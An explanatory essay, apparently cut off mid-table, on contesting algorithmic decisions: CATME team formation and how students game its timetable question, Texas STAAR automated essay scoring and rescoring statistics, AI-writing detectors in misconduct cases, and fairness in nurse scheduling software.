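Students mostly liked their teams, rating their satisfaction at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and only 9.4% gave a 1 or a 2. They were less sure about the program. 54.7% would recommend it for future courses, 15% would not, and the rest were undecided. Some thought they had just been lucky with their teammates. Others were relieved that they didn't have to look for partners, especially those who knew nobody on the course.

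The most common complaint, from 108 students, was that the lecturer had chosen the wrong criteria. Another 54 said nobody had told them how or why the program had put their team together. Twenty complained that it ignored whom they wanted to work with or avoid. But students disagreed about what the criteria should be. Many valued matching timetables, while 15 thought timetables changed too often to be given much weight. Some wanted at least one fluent English speaker in every team, and others worried about language barriers in mixed teams.

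The lecturers also disagreed about how to form teams, so a student who questions the criteria is not challenging an expert consensus. One lecturer mixed students with high and low grades so that the weaker ones could learn from the stronger. Another grouped students with similar grades, believing that weaker students work harder when they have nobody to rely on. Across the courses, the weights for gender ranged from −5 to +5.

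Some students suggested ways to have a say. One wanted to name a single teammate and have a good chance of being matched if that person named them too. Another proposed that after CATME assigned the groups, the members would meet, accept or decline the assignment, and get new groups if necessary.

Three of the lecturers saw the program's secrecy as an advantage. One had grouped women and minority students together and did not want them to feel singled out. The same lecturer liked students to believe that "we're not trying to manipulate them in any way although we are". Another said that "you can blame the software if things don't go right". In the later study by Hastings, Ojha and colleagues, five of the 21 lecturers interviewed also valued being able to blame the program, which one of them called "plausible deniability". Some had added questions they never meant to use, so students could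 not work out which answers counted.

Hiding the criteria to spare minority students embarrassment is understandable, but it also makes it harder to appeal. If Ines doesn't know that her lecturer wanted a programmer in every team, she can't point out that team 14 has none. Blaming the software is also misleading. Nine of the ten CATME users whom Hastings, Ojha and colleagues interviewed checked the teams themselves, and they often kept particular students together or apart, for instance because two of them had once dated. A lecturer who has already made exceptions for the students she happens to know about has little basis for telling the others that the program's decision is final.

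Six of the lecturers interviewed by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues saw the secrecy as a weakness. One said students often complained that nobody in their team knew a certain topic when a teammate had taken the relevant course. That lecturer wanted CATME to provide an anonymous summary of each team's strengths and weaknesses, which would have addressed the complaint without moving anyone to another team.

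### How friends gamed the timetable question

Another lecturer described how students had found a way to choose their own teammates. Two students who met in the same lab and wanted to work together would both say they were free from midnight to 4 a.m. on Wednesdays. Nobody else would pick those hours, so the program matched the pair, and "lo and behold they're always together". The lecturer thought this was dubious but did not much mind.

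The trick works because of how the program scores timetables. In the version that Layton and colleagues describe, the program counts the hours in the week when every member of a team is free and divides by 40, capping the score at 1. A team with 20 shared hours scores 0.5, and a team with none scores 0, even if three of its four members could meet every evening.

Suppose eight students must form two teams of four. Four are friends who can all program, and the other four are designers. The lecturer gives timetables a weight of 5 and a mix of skills a weight of only 1. A team's skills score is the number of different answers its members give, divided by the number of members. A team with both programmers and designers therefore scores 0.5, and a team with only one kind scores 0.25.

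Suppose that when everyone answers honestly, any four of the students share 20 free hours. Timetables then add 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points to every team's score. This gives each mixed team a total of 3, while a team of all programmers or all designers would score 2.75. The program therefore splits up the friends, as the lecturer intended.

Now suppose that the friends all claim to be free only from midnight to 4 a.m. on Wednesday. If the program splits them up, neither team has an hour when everyone is free, and both score 0.5, all of it for their mix of skills. If it puts the friends together, they share four hours, which adds 5 × 4/40 = 0.5 points to the 0.25 they get for skills, for a total of 0.75. The designers still score 2.75. The lowest team score is higher when the friends are together, so the program puts them on the same team, as they wanted.

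| Timetable weight | Friends' answers | Worst team's score if friends are apart | Worst team's score if friends are together | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Honest | 1.5 | 1.25 | Apart |
| 5 | Honest | 3 | 2.75 | Apart |
| 2 | False | 0.5 | 0.45 | Apart |
| 5 | False | 0.5 | 0.75 | Together |

With these numbers, the trick works if the timetable weight is above 2.5. The false answers wipe out the timetable score of any team that contains only some of the friends, so the higher the weight, the more worthwhile it is to confine the damage to one team. In the courses whose settings Jahanbakhsh and colleagues list, every lecturer who used timetables gave them a weight of 4 or 5.

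A lecturer could defeat this claim by giving skills a strength of 3. But the friends could then claim the same four hours every night, which would give them 28 shared hours and put them on the same team again.

The trick isn't certain to work. The program changes teams one swap at a time, so it can get stuck with two friends in each team, because moving a third friend across doesn't improve either team's score. In this example, about half of the random starting arrangements have at least three friends in one team, so with 50 attempts the program is almost sure to bring all four together. In a large class, far fewer starting arrangements would have three friends in one team. The trick also works better if the friends can fill a whole team. If only two of them lie, any team of four that includes either of them has no shared hours, and putting them together helps only by leaving one such team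 instead of two. The lecturer who thought that pairs were always together may have had small teams, or may have noticed only the successes.

The friends' success hurts the four designers, who told the truth and now have nobody to write the software. Even so, this kind of gaming is partly a way of asking to work with a friend, because the questionnaire had no place to name one. If the lecturer let each student name one partner, she could consider the request openly and check how it would affect the other teams. Some students would still cheat to get a whole team of strong friends, but those who only wanted one person they knew would have less reason to lie.

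### Letting the class choose the criteria

In *LIFT* (Learner Involvement in Forming Teams), Hastings, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) tested a more open approach in four engineering courses and one art course. Of the 936 students involved, 289 agreed to take part in the research. The researchers randomly assigned students, or whole course sections, to one of two conditions. In one, the lecturer set up CATME as usual. In the other, students spent a week proposing and discussing criteria online, with the option of hiding their names from classmates. They then voted on which criteria to use and suggested weights, which the researchers averaged.

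The students took this seriously, discussing 75 criteria across the five courses, including 48 that were not in CATME. They voted down astrological sign and favourite colour. The mechanical design class chose timetables, weekend meetings, whether people worked best in the morning or the evening, and several technical skills. Students tended to reject grades, gender and race, which lecturers often used. One lecturer had already begun to doubt whether grades were useful, and was delighted that the students had left them out.

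But the researchers had edited the ballot to remove duplicates, vague suggestions such as "equality", and a few criteria that CATME could not handle. They also removed "choosing own teammates" because it went against the spirit of forming teams by criteria. Students could therefore influence how the program sorted them, but could not vote to do without it. This was reasonable for an experiment on criteria, but it means LIFT cannot show how many students would have preferred to choose their own teammates.

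One student told the researchers that many teams had formed by agreeing to say they were free only at 8 a.m., and that many classmates learned of this only afterwards. Hastings, Kuznetsov and colleagues thought such collusion would be difficult when the program used many criteria. They suggested taking skills information from course records and collecting students' answers before telling them how much each criterion counted. Neither step would do much to stop students from lying about their availability, since course records don't show when people are free and anyone can guess that the question matters.

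The statistical analysis covers only 132 students from three of the courses. The researchers left out one course because teamwork was a minor part of it, and another because some students had changed teams halfway through. They found no significant difference between the two conditions in project grades, which averaged 93 out of 100, or in students' satisfaction with their teams and with the process. Students' sense of having a say did not differ significantly either. The median rating was 5 out of 7 where the class had chosen the criteria and 4 where the lecturer had. The *p*-value was 0.08, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if it made no difference who chose the criteria. Because the researchers ran several tests, they counted a result as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.006.

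The experiment, which involved 132 people, found no significant effect. The researchers calculated that they had a 93% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (a correlation of 0.3) but only a 21% chance of detecting a small one (0.1). Those figures assume the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With the stricter threshold the researchers used, the chances fall to about 76% and 6%. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that letting the class choose did no great harm to grades or satisfaction, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

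The evidence that students felt no greater sense of control is weaker, because the ratings did differ in the expected direction. The comparison group had also discussed teamwork and filled in a questionnaire about themselves, which may have felt like having a say. Hastings, Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that a small improvement would not justify the effort of a new process. That makes sense if the aim is better grades, but students in both groups rated having a say as important, with a median of 6 out of 7. If having a say is valuable in itself, the process may be worthwhile as long as the projects don't suffer.

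Hastings (2023), in *Supporting instructor decisions on algorithmic team formation through integrating stakeholder voices*, also reports an experiment comparing teams built from a lecturer's criteria with random teams. The two did not differ significantly in satisfaction, in how well members thought they had performed, or in psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished. This is another null result, but it gives lecturers a reason to hesitate before refusing a swap because it would spoil a carefully balanced team.

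Voting also has a drawback that doesn't show up in these averages. The software engineering course in the LIFT experiment had only 12 women among its 130 students. CATME can try to avoid leaving one woman alone in a team of men, but a class like that might vote not to use gender at all. The researchers suggest that lecturers may need to include gender and race even if the class doesn't choose them, and should explain why. The students' vote would then be advice that the lecturer can overrule for stated reasons. A similar practice continues at the University of Illinois, where *Complete the team formation criteria survey* (2024) asks students on one course to suggest weights for CATME after reading about the project and researching what makes a good design team.

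### Letting people choose their teammates

Gomez-Zara, Kam and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting Team Diversity and Performance by Enabling Agency and Fairness Criteria*, tested the option that LIFT had ruled out. In their experiment, 332 people formed 83 teams of four and spent 20 minutes designing a campaign to recruit volunteer drivers for cancer patients. The researchers varied whether people could choose their teammates and whether the software took account of "fairness criteria", meaning diversity in age, gender, race and relevant skills. This gave four conditions:

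- The software assigned people to teams at random.
- It assigned them to the most diverse teams it could find.
- It let them search for teammates, and ranked the candidates by how well they matched the search.
- It let them search in the same way, but moved candidates who would make the team more diverse up the list.

Ten marketing and communication students judged the campaigns for originality. Teams whose members had chosen from the diversity-adjusted list scored highest, and significantly higher than teams whose members had chosen from the ordinary list. People who could choose their teammates were also more satisfied with them than people whom the software had assigned to diverse teams. The most diverse teams talked less among themselves, and one member reported feeling too uncomfortable to share ideas.

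This suggests that a lecturer could let students choose their teammates but steer them towards people with skills their team lacks. But the evidence is weak for a course, because a 20-minute task is too short for anyone to stop doing their share, and fewer than eight of the participants knew each other beforehand. Ines wants to join two friends, and an experiment among strangers can't show whether friends work better together or just enjoy it more.

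Older studies of self-chosen teams conflict. According to the review by Layton and colleagues, one study found that students often named self-chosen teams as their best experiences, which fits the idea that friends feel more responsible to each other. In another, self-chosen teams accounted for 40% of students' worst group experiences and only 22% of their best. A student who knows no one on the course may struggle to find a team, and if she is left over, she will know that her classmates passed her over. In the experiment by Gomez-Zara and colleagues, the software placed anyone left over in a team with room, but 42 people worked alone because the numbers in some sessions did not divide by four.

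Researchers are still looking for ways to combine the two aims. *A Hierarchical Integer Linear Programming Approach for Optimizing Team Formation in Education* (2025) proposes a mathematical method that considers both personal compatibility and skills. According to the paper, lecturers in larger courses often know too little about students' preferences to take them into account themselves. This is another reason to ask students for their preferences before the program runs, when meeting them won't disrupt anyone's work.

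### Changing teams after the announcement

None of these experiments measured what happens when students can turn down a team after meeting it, as the student in the CATME survey proposed. The argument for allowing this is that some problems appear only after teams are announced. Lecturers can't predict from a questionnaire that two people will irritate each other, and a student may not know that she needs to avoid someone until she sees the name on the list. Lecturers already separate former couples when they happen to know about them. A private way to ask for a change would give the same protection to students whose lecturers don't know about their past relationships.

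The main argument against giving students a say is that the exercise may be meant to teach them to work with people they did not choose. Hastings, Ojha and colleagues interviewed 21 lecturers, of whom 15 said they wanted to teach teamwork skills and 14 said they were preparing students for jobs in industry. Many students also value working with unfamiliar people. In the survey by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 43 mentioned it as a strength of CATME, while 20 complained that the software ignored their preferences.

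If that is the aim, the lecturer can give it as her reason for refusing Ines's request to join her friends, but it is a poor reason for refusing every request. Employees can ask a manager to move them, and a student also learns about teamwork by explaining why a team isn't working. Nor do students need to work with the same strangers all term to meet that aim. Some courses in the CATME survey had as many as five group projects, so a lecturer could assign the first team and allow more choice later. In the LIFT art course, some students changed teams between two five-week projects, so they didn't leave any work unfinished.

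The effect on the classmates left behind is a more serious difficulty. If anyone could decline a team without giving a reason, strong students could keep declining until they got strong teammates. The last teams to form would be made up of students others had turned down, and those students would probably know it. The lecturer could reduce this risk by allowing only one round of changes and asking students to send her their reasons privately, though she would still have to find new places for those who asked to move.

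A swap avoids that problem. Suppose Ines finds someone in team 9 who is willing to take her place in team 14. The lecturer can apply the test CATME uses and look at the weaker of the two teams before and after the swap. If the weaker team would be no weaker than before, the other six students have little to lose. If team 14 would lose its only programmer, the lecturer should refuse, even though both students have agreed to swap.

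But students with plenty of friends will find a swap partner more easily than those without, so requiring one is fair only when the request is a matter of taste. If Ines can't make team 14's meetings because of her father, the lecturer herself should find her another team.

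## What happens when machine-given marks and cheating flags are challenged?

A test mark is easier to reopen than Ines's team placement. Moving Ines disrupts two teams, and no standard can show that team 9 was the correct place for her. But a second person can read the same essay against the same marking scheme, and a higher mark for one pupil takes nothing away from the others. According to Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, Texas schools made 64,489 requests in spring 2026 for a person to re-mark written answers on reading tests, up from 21,620 in 2025 and 2,758 in 2024.

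### How the engine marks an essay

Texas pupils take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade, at age eight or nine, into high school. Since 2023, state law has required at least a quarter of the points on the tests to come from questions that are not multiple choice. Pupils wrote about 15.8 million answers to such questions in 2024, and the state had 21 days to return the results, according to the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, estimated that having people mark everything would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. In December 2023 it began using an automated scoring engine. TechSpot's *Texas is replacing thousands of human exam scorers with AI* reports that the agency had hired about 6,000 temporary markers the year before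 and now expected to need fewer than 2,000.

The engine predicts the mark a person would give. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes its training. Pupils first answer each new question in a trial that does not affect their scores. Teachers agree on sample answers for each mark, and trained markers use these to mark the rest. Developers train the engine on some of the marked answers and test it on others. The agency requires the engine to agree with human markers as often as they agree with one another. The engine is not a chatbot, and it doesn't learn from one answer to the next.

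An essay gets up to 3 points for its ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. When people do the marking, two of them read each essay and the agency adds their marks for a total out of 10. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains that the engine imitates this arrangement. Developers fit one model to the first marker's scores and another to the second's, using measures of grammar, spelling, paragraphing, sentence variety and meaning. A few days after testing closes, they refit both models to part of a random sample of that spring's answers that people have marked, then run all the answers through the engine again.

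In spring 2024 the engine alone marked about 72% of 9.7 million reading answers, and the rest went to people. About a tenth of all answers were sent to people at random to check the engine. Others were sent because they contained unfamiliar words or because the engine's prediction was especially uncertain, often for an answer on the border between two marks. A person's mark always replaces the engine's. But some pupils get a zero without anyone reading their work. The engine gives 0 to any essay that has eight words or fewer, or that copies at least 80% of its text from the passage or the question. Those two rules covered nearly 9% of essays in 2024.

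### Asking for a second mark

A parent or a school district can ask for a person to mark an answer again, and the district's testing staff submit the request. The mark can go up but not down. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, the district pays $50 if the mark does not improve and nothing if it does.

The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives rescoring results up to late July 2025. Pupils took more than 3 million reading tests that school year. Districts submitted about 21,600 of them for rescoring, and 28% of those scores had changed by then. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests, of which 35% received higher scores. The year before, Dallas asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers, and about 43% gained points.

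Dallas would therefore owe fees on the 65% of its tests that did not improve, about 3,520 tests. The total would be $176,000, or $93 for each test whose score rose. Few parents could spread the risk over many tests like this. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most pupils come from low-income families, doubted that parents there would risk $50 on a second opinion. Districts also have their own reason to pay, because STAAR results largely determine the A to F grades the state gives schools, and consecutive failing grades can lead to a state takeover.

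The pupils benefited too. Dallas submitted tests from 59 pupils at Jones's school, and 22 came back with higher marks. Seven of those pupils moved from failing their English test to passing. Some no longer had to take remedial English, one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, and another had room in her timetable for an advanced course. But the new marks came weeks after term ended, and Jones realised that some pupils had missed out on the medals he had bought for those who met their goals.

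A correction can also come too late for a decision that depends on it. Arlington, another large district, submitted 4,370 requests in 2025. According to the Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal*, the agency told the district in late July that a problem at the agency would keep the new marks out of that year's school ratings. District officials said five schools had received lower grades than they deserved as a result, and they planned to appeal the ratings too. The newspaper also cited a television report that Arlington had spent over $200,000 on rescoring. That is probably the amount before refunds, since 4,370 requests would cost about $164,000 if a quarter of them succeeded and were refunded.

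In *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* (2025), Tricia Cave, writing for a Texas teachers' association, objects to the fee itself because districts already running deficits must either accept marks they distrust or find the money to question them. Making rescores free would answer that complaint, but districts could then submit every test, and the agency would be back to marking by hand. On the 2026 figures, the fees for unsuccessful requests would come to about $2.6 million, far less than the extra cost of having people mark everything in the first place.

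### Why the success rate is not the engine's error rate

It is tempting to read Dallas's 35% as the share of marks that the engine gets wrong. The rates vary too much for that.

| Who asked | Year | Submitted | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Texas districts | 2025, by late July | about 21,600 tests | 28% |
| All Texas districts | 2026 | 64,489 requests | 21% |
| Dallas | 2024 | more than 4,600 answers | about 43% |
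| Dallas | 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Dallas, third grade only | 2025 | about 450 tests | 85% |
| Arlington | 2025, partial results | 4,370 requests | 25% in grades 3–8, 16% in high school |
| Alpine, a small rural district | 2025 | 79 tests | about 37% |

Districts choose which tests to send. Suppose the engine marks 10,000 essays and gives 200 of them marks that are too low. Teachers who know their pupils pick out 400 surprising results, including 140 of the 200. The success rate is then 35%, though the engine marked only 2% of all the essays too low. If the district sends 4,000 essays instead, it may find 180 of the 200, but its success rate falls to 4.5% even though the engine hasn't changed. Something similar may explain why the statewide rate fell in 2026 as requests tripled.

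The agency prefers to compare the number of changed scores with the total number of written answers. More than 3.2 million pupils took the reading tests in spring 2026, and rescoring changed less than 0.5% of the written answers, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). But nobody requested rescoring for most of the other answers, so this figure can understate the error rate.

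Human markers also disagree with each other. In the random sample from spring 2024, two human markers gave an essay the same score for ideas, or for conventions, only about 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the grade and the trait. The models matched a human marker at similar rates. A rescore would therefore change many marks even if a person had given the first one. Because a rescore can only raise a mark, the published rate also leaves out every essay that the second reader thought deserved a lower one.

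Menchaca's figures for 2026 make it hard to blame the engine for every successful request. Of the more than 13,300 scores that went up, people had given 42% of the original marks and the engine 58%. Since people mark only about a quarter of answers, rescoring raised their marks roughly twice as often, in proportion, as the engine's. This doesn't show that people are worse markers, because the engine passes its hardest cases to them, and districts may not have challenged the two kinds of mark equally often.

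About 70% of the third-grade tests that Texas districts submitted for rescoring in 2025 received higher scores. In Dallas the figure was 85%, and in nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least 4 points out of 10. Small disagreements between markers about spelling should not produce differences that large.

The marking scheme may partly explain the size of the changes. An essay that gets 0 for ideas also gets 0 for conventions, however well the pupil spells, and the total counts each mark twice. If the engine gives a third-grader's essay 0 for ideas and a person then gives it 1 for ideas and 1 for conventions, changing one doubtful judgement raises the total from 0 to 4. If districts sent in mainly essays with unexpected zeros, they would find many such jumps even if the engine was not harsh on third-graders in general. The 2024 sample gave no sign of general harshness, since on average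 the engine marked third-graders a little lower than people did for conventions but a little higher for ideas.

The random sample is better evidence of the engine's error rate, because it shows how closely the engine's marks match human markers' on ordinary work. But Dallas's 450 third-grade tests are a cluster of strange results that somebody should investigate.

### The districts in court

Five districts cited these doubts when they sued Mike Morath, the state's education commissioner, to stop the state from publishing its school ratings for 2024. Another 28 joined them on the morning of the hearing. They won at first, but on July 3, 2025, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed the decision and dismissed the case.

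The districts had pointed to sudden drops in scores and to their success with rescoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister answered that written questions do not have precise marks, and that a rescore could show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". The state had called experts in educational testing, including Andrew Ho of Harvard, who thought the low scores reflected a real decline in achievement. The districts had called experienced school administrators but no testing experts. The court held that an administrator's suspicion about the software was not evidence that it was unreliable.

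The court ruled on what the districts had proved and whether they could sue a state official at all, without testing the engine itself. The ruling left the districts in a difficult position because the agency held most of the data they would have needed. They had asked for tables of rescoring requests and essay scores broken down by school and type of pupil. A dissenting judge would have let them seek more information before the court decided whether to dismiss the case. The majority thought this would mean searching through millions of answers.

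Brister was right that the second mark is not necessarily the correct one. But his argument is weaker as a defence of the engine, because Texas already gives the human mark priority. The agency trains the engine to predict human marks, judges it by how well it agrees with them, and replaces its mark whenever a person has given one. A pupil whose essay falls into the random sample gets the human mark without asking. It seems odd to tell a pupil outside the sample that there is no reason to prefer a human mark.

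Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, was not reassured. "One time may be an outlier. I consider two times a pattern," she told reporters that July. She wanted changes to the engine but did not insist on abolishing it. Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent in Alpine, accepted that markers vary but objected that the state's school ratings treat each score as definitive and allow for no margin of error. Her objection holds even if the engine is as good as any human marker. Two competent readers often disagree by a point, so a system that sends a pupil to remedial classes over one point should check the mark first.

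### Re-marking without waiting for a request

Texas has since adopted a version of this idea. House Bill 8 requires the state to automatically re-mark certain reading tests by hand from the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced an earlier start, with a person re-marking the essay of any pupil whose total score is one point short of the next performance level, such as a pass, from December 2025. Districts can still request other rescores (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

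The agency already sent answers to human markers when the engine had low confidence in its mark. Under the new rule, a person also reads an essay if one more point would let the pupil pass, even when the engine has high confidence in its mark. Nobody has to notice the problem, risk $50 or persuade a district that the case is worth sending. The agency also uses its markers' time where a small disagreement matters most.

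However, the rule misses large mistakes. If the pass mark is 30, a pupil with 29 gets a second reading, but a pupil with 26 doesn't, even if the engine gave her essay 0 and a person would have given it 4, enough to pass. The Dallas third-graders whose scores rose by 4 points or more could easily have been in her position. Automatic review near the pass mark therefore works best when pupils can also request a review. The state could also re-mark any essay that scores far below what the rest of the pupil's test would predict.

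A third kind of correction took place in September 2026, and some readers may have confused it with the argument over the engine, which had marked none of the answers involved. The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 pupils gained credit after the agency reviewed answers in which they had typed a number, a word or a short phrase. Subject experts looked for answers that the original rules did not anticipate, such as "ferst" for "first". Scores rose on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million tests, and nine schools and five districts received better ratings.

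This one review raised about twice as many pupils' scores as all the rescoring requests that spring, without a separate request for each pupil. This was possible because a spelling rule affects every pupil who makes the same mistake, whereas someone has to read each misjudged essay.

### When software accuses a student of cheating

A Texas district can have a person rescore an essay by asking, without having to prove that the first mark was wrong. Accusations of cheating are harder to review because a lecturer may not be able to tell from the essay alone whether the student used a chatbot.

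Universities often begin a cheating case with an AI-writing detector, a program that estimates how much of a text came from AI. Even a fairly good detector can't prove by itself that a student cheated. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The detector flags 80 of those and 18 (2%) of the 900 that students wrote themselves, so about one flagged student in five is innocent. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the same detector would flag 16 of them and about 20 of the others, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent. A university can't tell from one essay's score how many students used AI, so it can't tell how likely a flagged student is to be innocent.

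The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called those figures substantially overstated. About a quarter of all referrals were dismissed after an investigation. The university had asked some accused students for their notes and internet search histories, which left them to do much of the work of proving their innocence. It stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

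The one-quarter figure shows that investigators who looked beyond the first accusation often found too little to support it. Like Dallas's 35%, it isn't an error rate, because an innocent student who had deleted her drafts might have lost her case, and a guilty one with a good story might have won. But it covers all referrals, whatever evidence prompted them, so it avoids the problem that only some people appeal.

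The outcomes of several individual cases have depended on what evidence the university had besides the AI flag. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a final-year student in Houston received an F after being accused of submitting AI-generated work, then won an appeal. In New York, a student at Adelphi University had to go to court. The court overturned the university's finding in January 2026, according to DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief. The court faulted the university for relying too much on Turnitin's AI detector and for failing to offer the appeal that its own procedures required. Turnitin's detector had rated the essay 100% AI-generated, but the student submitted results from several other detectors that rated it 0%.

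Those results are good evidence that a detector's score should not decide a case, but weaker evidence that the student wrote the essay, since anyone accused could try several detectors and submit only the favourable results. Drafts and version histories are better evidence of authorship because they show how the essay developed. A short conversation about the essay can also help, although a nervous student may do badly and a well-prepared cheat may do well.

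Ali (2026), in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*, reports that a court upheld a Dubai student's dismissal for using AI in a thesis, citing academic misconduct and fabricated references. A false reference is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, because anybody can look for the source, the student can produce it if it exists, and inventing one is misconduct whether or not a chatbot was involved.

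These cases suggest that, to be fair, a university should produce something specific that the student can answer, such as a reference that does not exist or a passage she cannot explain, before it asks for her drafts. Universities may object that AI often leaves no such trace, and this rule will let some cheats escape. But when the only evidence is a score, punishing the student means accepting an unknown chance that she is innocent. A university that finds the rule too lenient can supervise more of its assessments.

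Students also need to know why they lost. Angus Shaw, the University of Victoria's ombudsperson, hears students' complaints independently. In his report for 2025, he made recommendations on unclear decision-making in misconduct cases (Harris, 2026, *UVic Ombudsperson calls for clearer academic misconduct and concession decisions*). Fewer of his cases concerned misconduct than academic concessions, the allowances a university makes for students whose circumstances disrupt their studies. Clear reasons matter in both kinds of case, but especially after an accusation. If a decision doesn't state whether the panel relied on the detector, the references or the student's own answers, the student can't tell what to dispute on appeal.

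Some exam-monitoring programs film students and flag unusual movements, while others log what students open on their computers. A reviewer who watches the film may see at once that a student looked away because someone knocked at the door, but logs are harder to interpret. In 2021 Dartmouth's medical school accused 17 students of looking up course material during remote exams, relying on activity records from Canvas, its online learning platform. The New York Times found that students' devices could create such records automatically while nobody was using them, and the school eventually dropped all the charges. To defend themselves, the students needed an explanation of how Canvas recorded activity rather than notes or drafts, and the school was in a much better position than they were to get that explanation before accusing anyone.

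## What happens when workers ask for different shifts?

Somebody has to work each shift, so it can't be withdrawn the way an accusation of cheating can. If a nurse gets Saturday off, a colleague usually works it instead. Most shift requests are preference requests, such as asking for the day off to go to a wedding. A few are appeals, such as when the rota puts someone on a day she had marked as unavailable.

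### How software builds a rota

Scheduling software considers staff requests only after it has applied rules that it may not break. Each shift needs a minimum number of qualified staff, and the law limits how long people can work and how soon they can return. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) describes how a Japanese hospital records each request as a nurse, a date and a shift, marked as wanted or unwanted. The software also checks the end of the previous month and the first week of the next, because otherwise it might give someone an evening shift that ends at 00:45 on the 1st and an early one that starts at 06:00 the same morning. The hospital lets head nurses adjust the result because they know things about their staff that nobody has written down.

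Suppose a ward has ten nurses and needs three on Saturday morning, two in the evening and one at night. Four can have the day off, so if six ask for it, at least two will be turned down, however good the software is. If every shift also needs a qualified leader, and only four of the ten nurses can lead, at most one of those four can be off. If two of them ask and nobody else does, the ward must still turn one down, even though it can spare four people that day. A nurse who doesn't know the rule about leaders might think the refusal was a mistake or a grudge.

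*Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2022) explains that when no rota satisfies both the rules and every wish, typical software drops conditions that count as less important, such as somebody's wish, until it finds a rota that works.

When requests conflict, the scheduling software's settings determine whose it refuses. Suppose two nurses want the same day off four times in a month, and only one can have it each time. If the software only minimises the number of refusals, it treats refusing each nurse twice and refusing one nurse four times as equally good. If it squares each nurse's refusals before adding them up and minimises that total, the even split scores 2² + 2² = 8 and the uneven one scores 4² = 16, so it picks the even split. The nurses may never learn that somebody chose between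 these formulas.

The software can also miss solutions that people would find. In an example from Uhde and colleagues, two workers want the same Friday evening off, one for a concert and the other to see an old friend. The concert has a fixed date, but the friend may be free on Thursday. A phone call could resolve the conflict, but the software can only refuse one of the workers.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that ward managers still often write rotas by hand, and that few studies have tested AI scheduling in real workplaces. It cites one system, used for 156 nurses, that greatly reduced errors and the time spent on scheduling. Nurses who engaged more with the system's explanations were more satisfied, though this may be because satisfied nurses are more willing to read explanations.

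### Equal shares or the greatest need?

In *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020), Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues asked healthcare workers what makes a rota fair. They began by interviewing three nurses at a retirement home. All three favoured equality in general, and one said people get upset if someone has one weekend off and a colleague has three. But when discussing particular clashes, the nurses considered need and thought, for example, that a doctor's appointment should count for more than a hairdresser's.

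The researchers then tested this on 51 healthcare workers, nearly all in Germany. When asked what fair scheduling meant to them, 25 mentioned only equality, 11 only need, and 11 both. Nobody suggested rewarding people for their work. Each participant then read 18 short stories in which they and a colleague wanted the same day off. One person might have a medical appointment, while the other had been granted few recent requests or had often covered for sick colleagues. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of decisions based on need at 5.06 on average, compared with 4.57 for decisions that evened out past granted requests and 4.11 for those that rewarded extra work.

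These answers are consistent. Giving everyone the same number of free weekends is a sensible rule when nobody knows who will need which weekend. Once two people want the same Saturday, an equal split is no longer possible, and it seems natural to ask who needs it more. But people without obvious needs may lose out repeatedly. One nurse interviewed had heard that she could "easily work 12 or 13 days in a row" because she was young and had no other obligations, and she felt that her colleagues saw her as a robot.

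In some participants' stories the software made the decision, and in others the two colleagues made it together. Participants rated joint decisions 4.84 for fairness and the software's decisions 4.33. This is weak evidence that people prefer to decide for themselves, because a difference that large would occur about 7% or 8% of the time if who decided had no effect on the ratings. The stories also left out the hard part, which is getting the colleagues to agree.

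Employers seldom explain which idea of fairness they follow. *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design* cites a review of 46 health service policies on rotas. All the policies aimed at fairness, but none defined it. In the paper's own research, managers overwhelmingly said that they tried to treat requests fairly, while many nurses and midwives thought that the same people always got what they asked for. Both groups may be sincere, because staff see who has the weekend off but not the manager's reasons for the decision.

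Bieri and Matt (2025) thought that scheduling software lacked a basis in what workers consider fair, so for *Algorithmic Fairness in Shift Scheduling* they interviewed 19 healthcare workers from three Swiss hospitals and used the interviews to work out norms specific to shift work. Each workplace would still have a lot to settle for itself. Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling*, point out that letting someone work only on Mondays and Tuesdays can be fair on one ward and unfair on another.

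### Letting colleagues settle a clash

In their 2022 experiment, Uhde and colleagues asked 94 German-speaking healthcare workers to imagine four conflicts over time off. Of these workers, 41 read that the software settled each conflict, while the other 53 read that colleagues first tried to find a solution and the software decided only if they failed. Both groups rated the fairness of the process from 1 to 7 without learning who got the time off.

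| Situation | Colleagues try first | Software decides |
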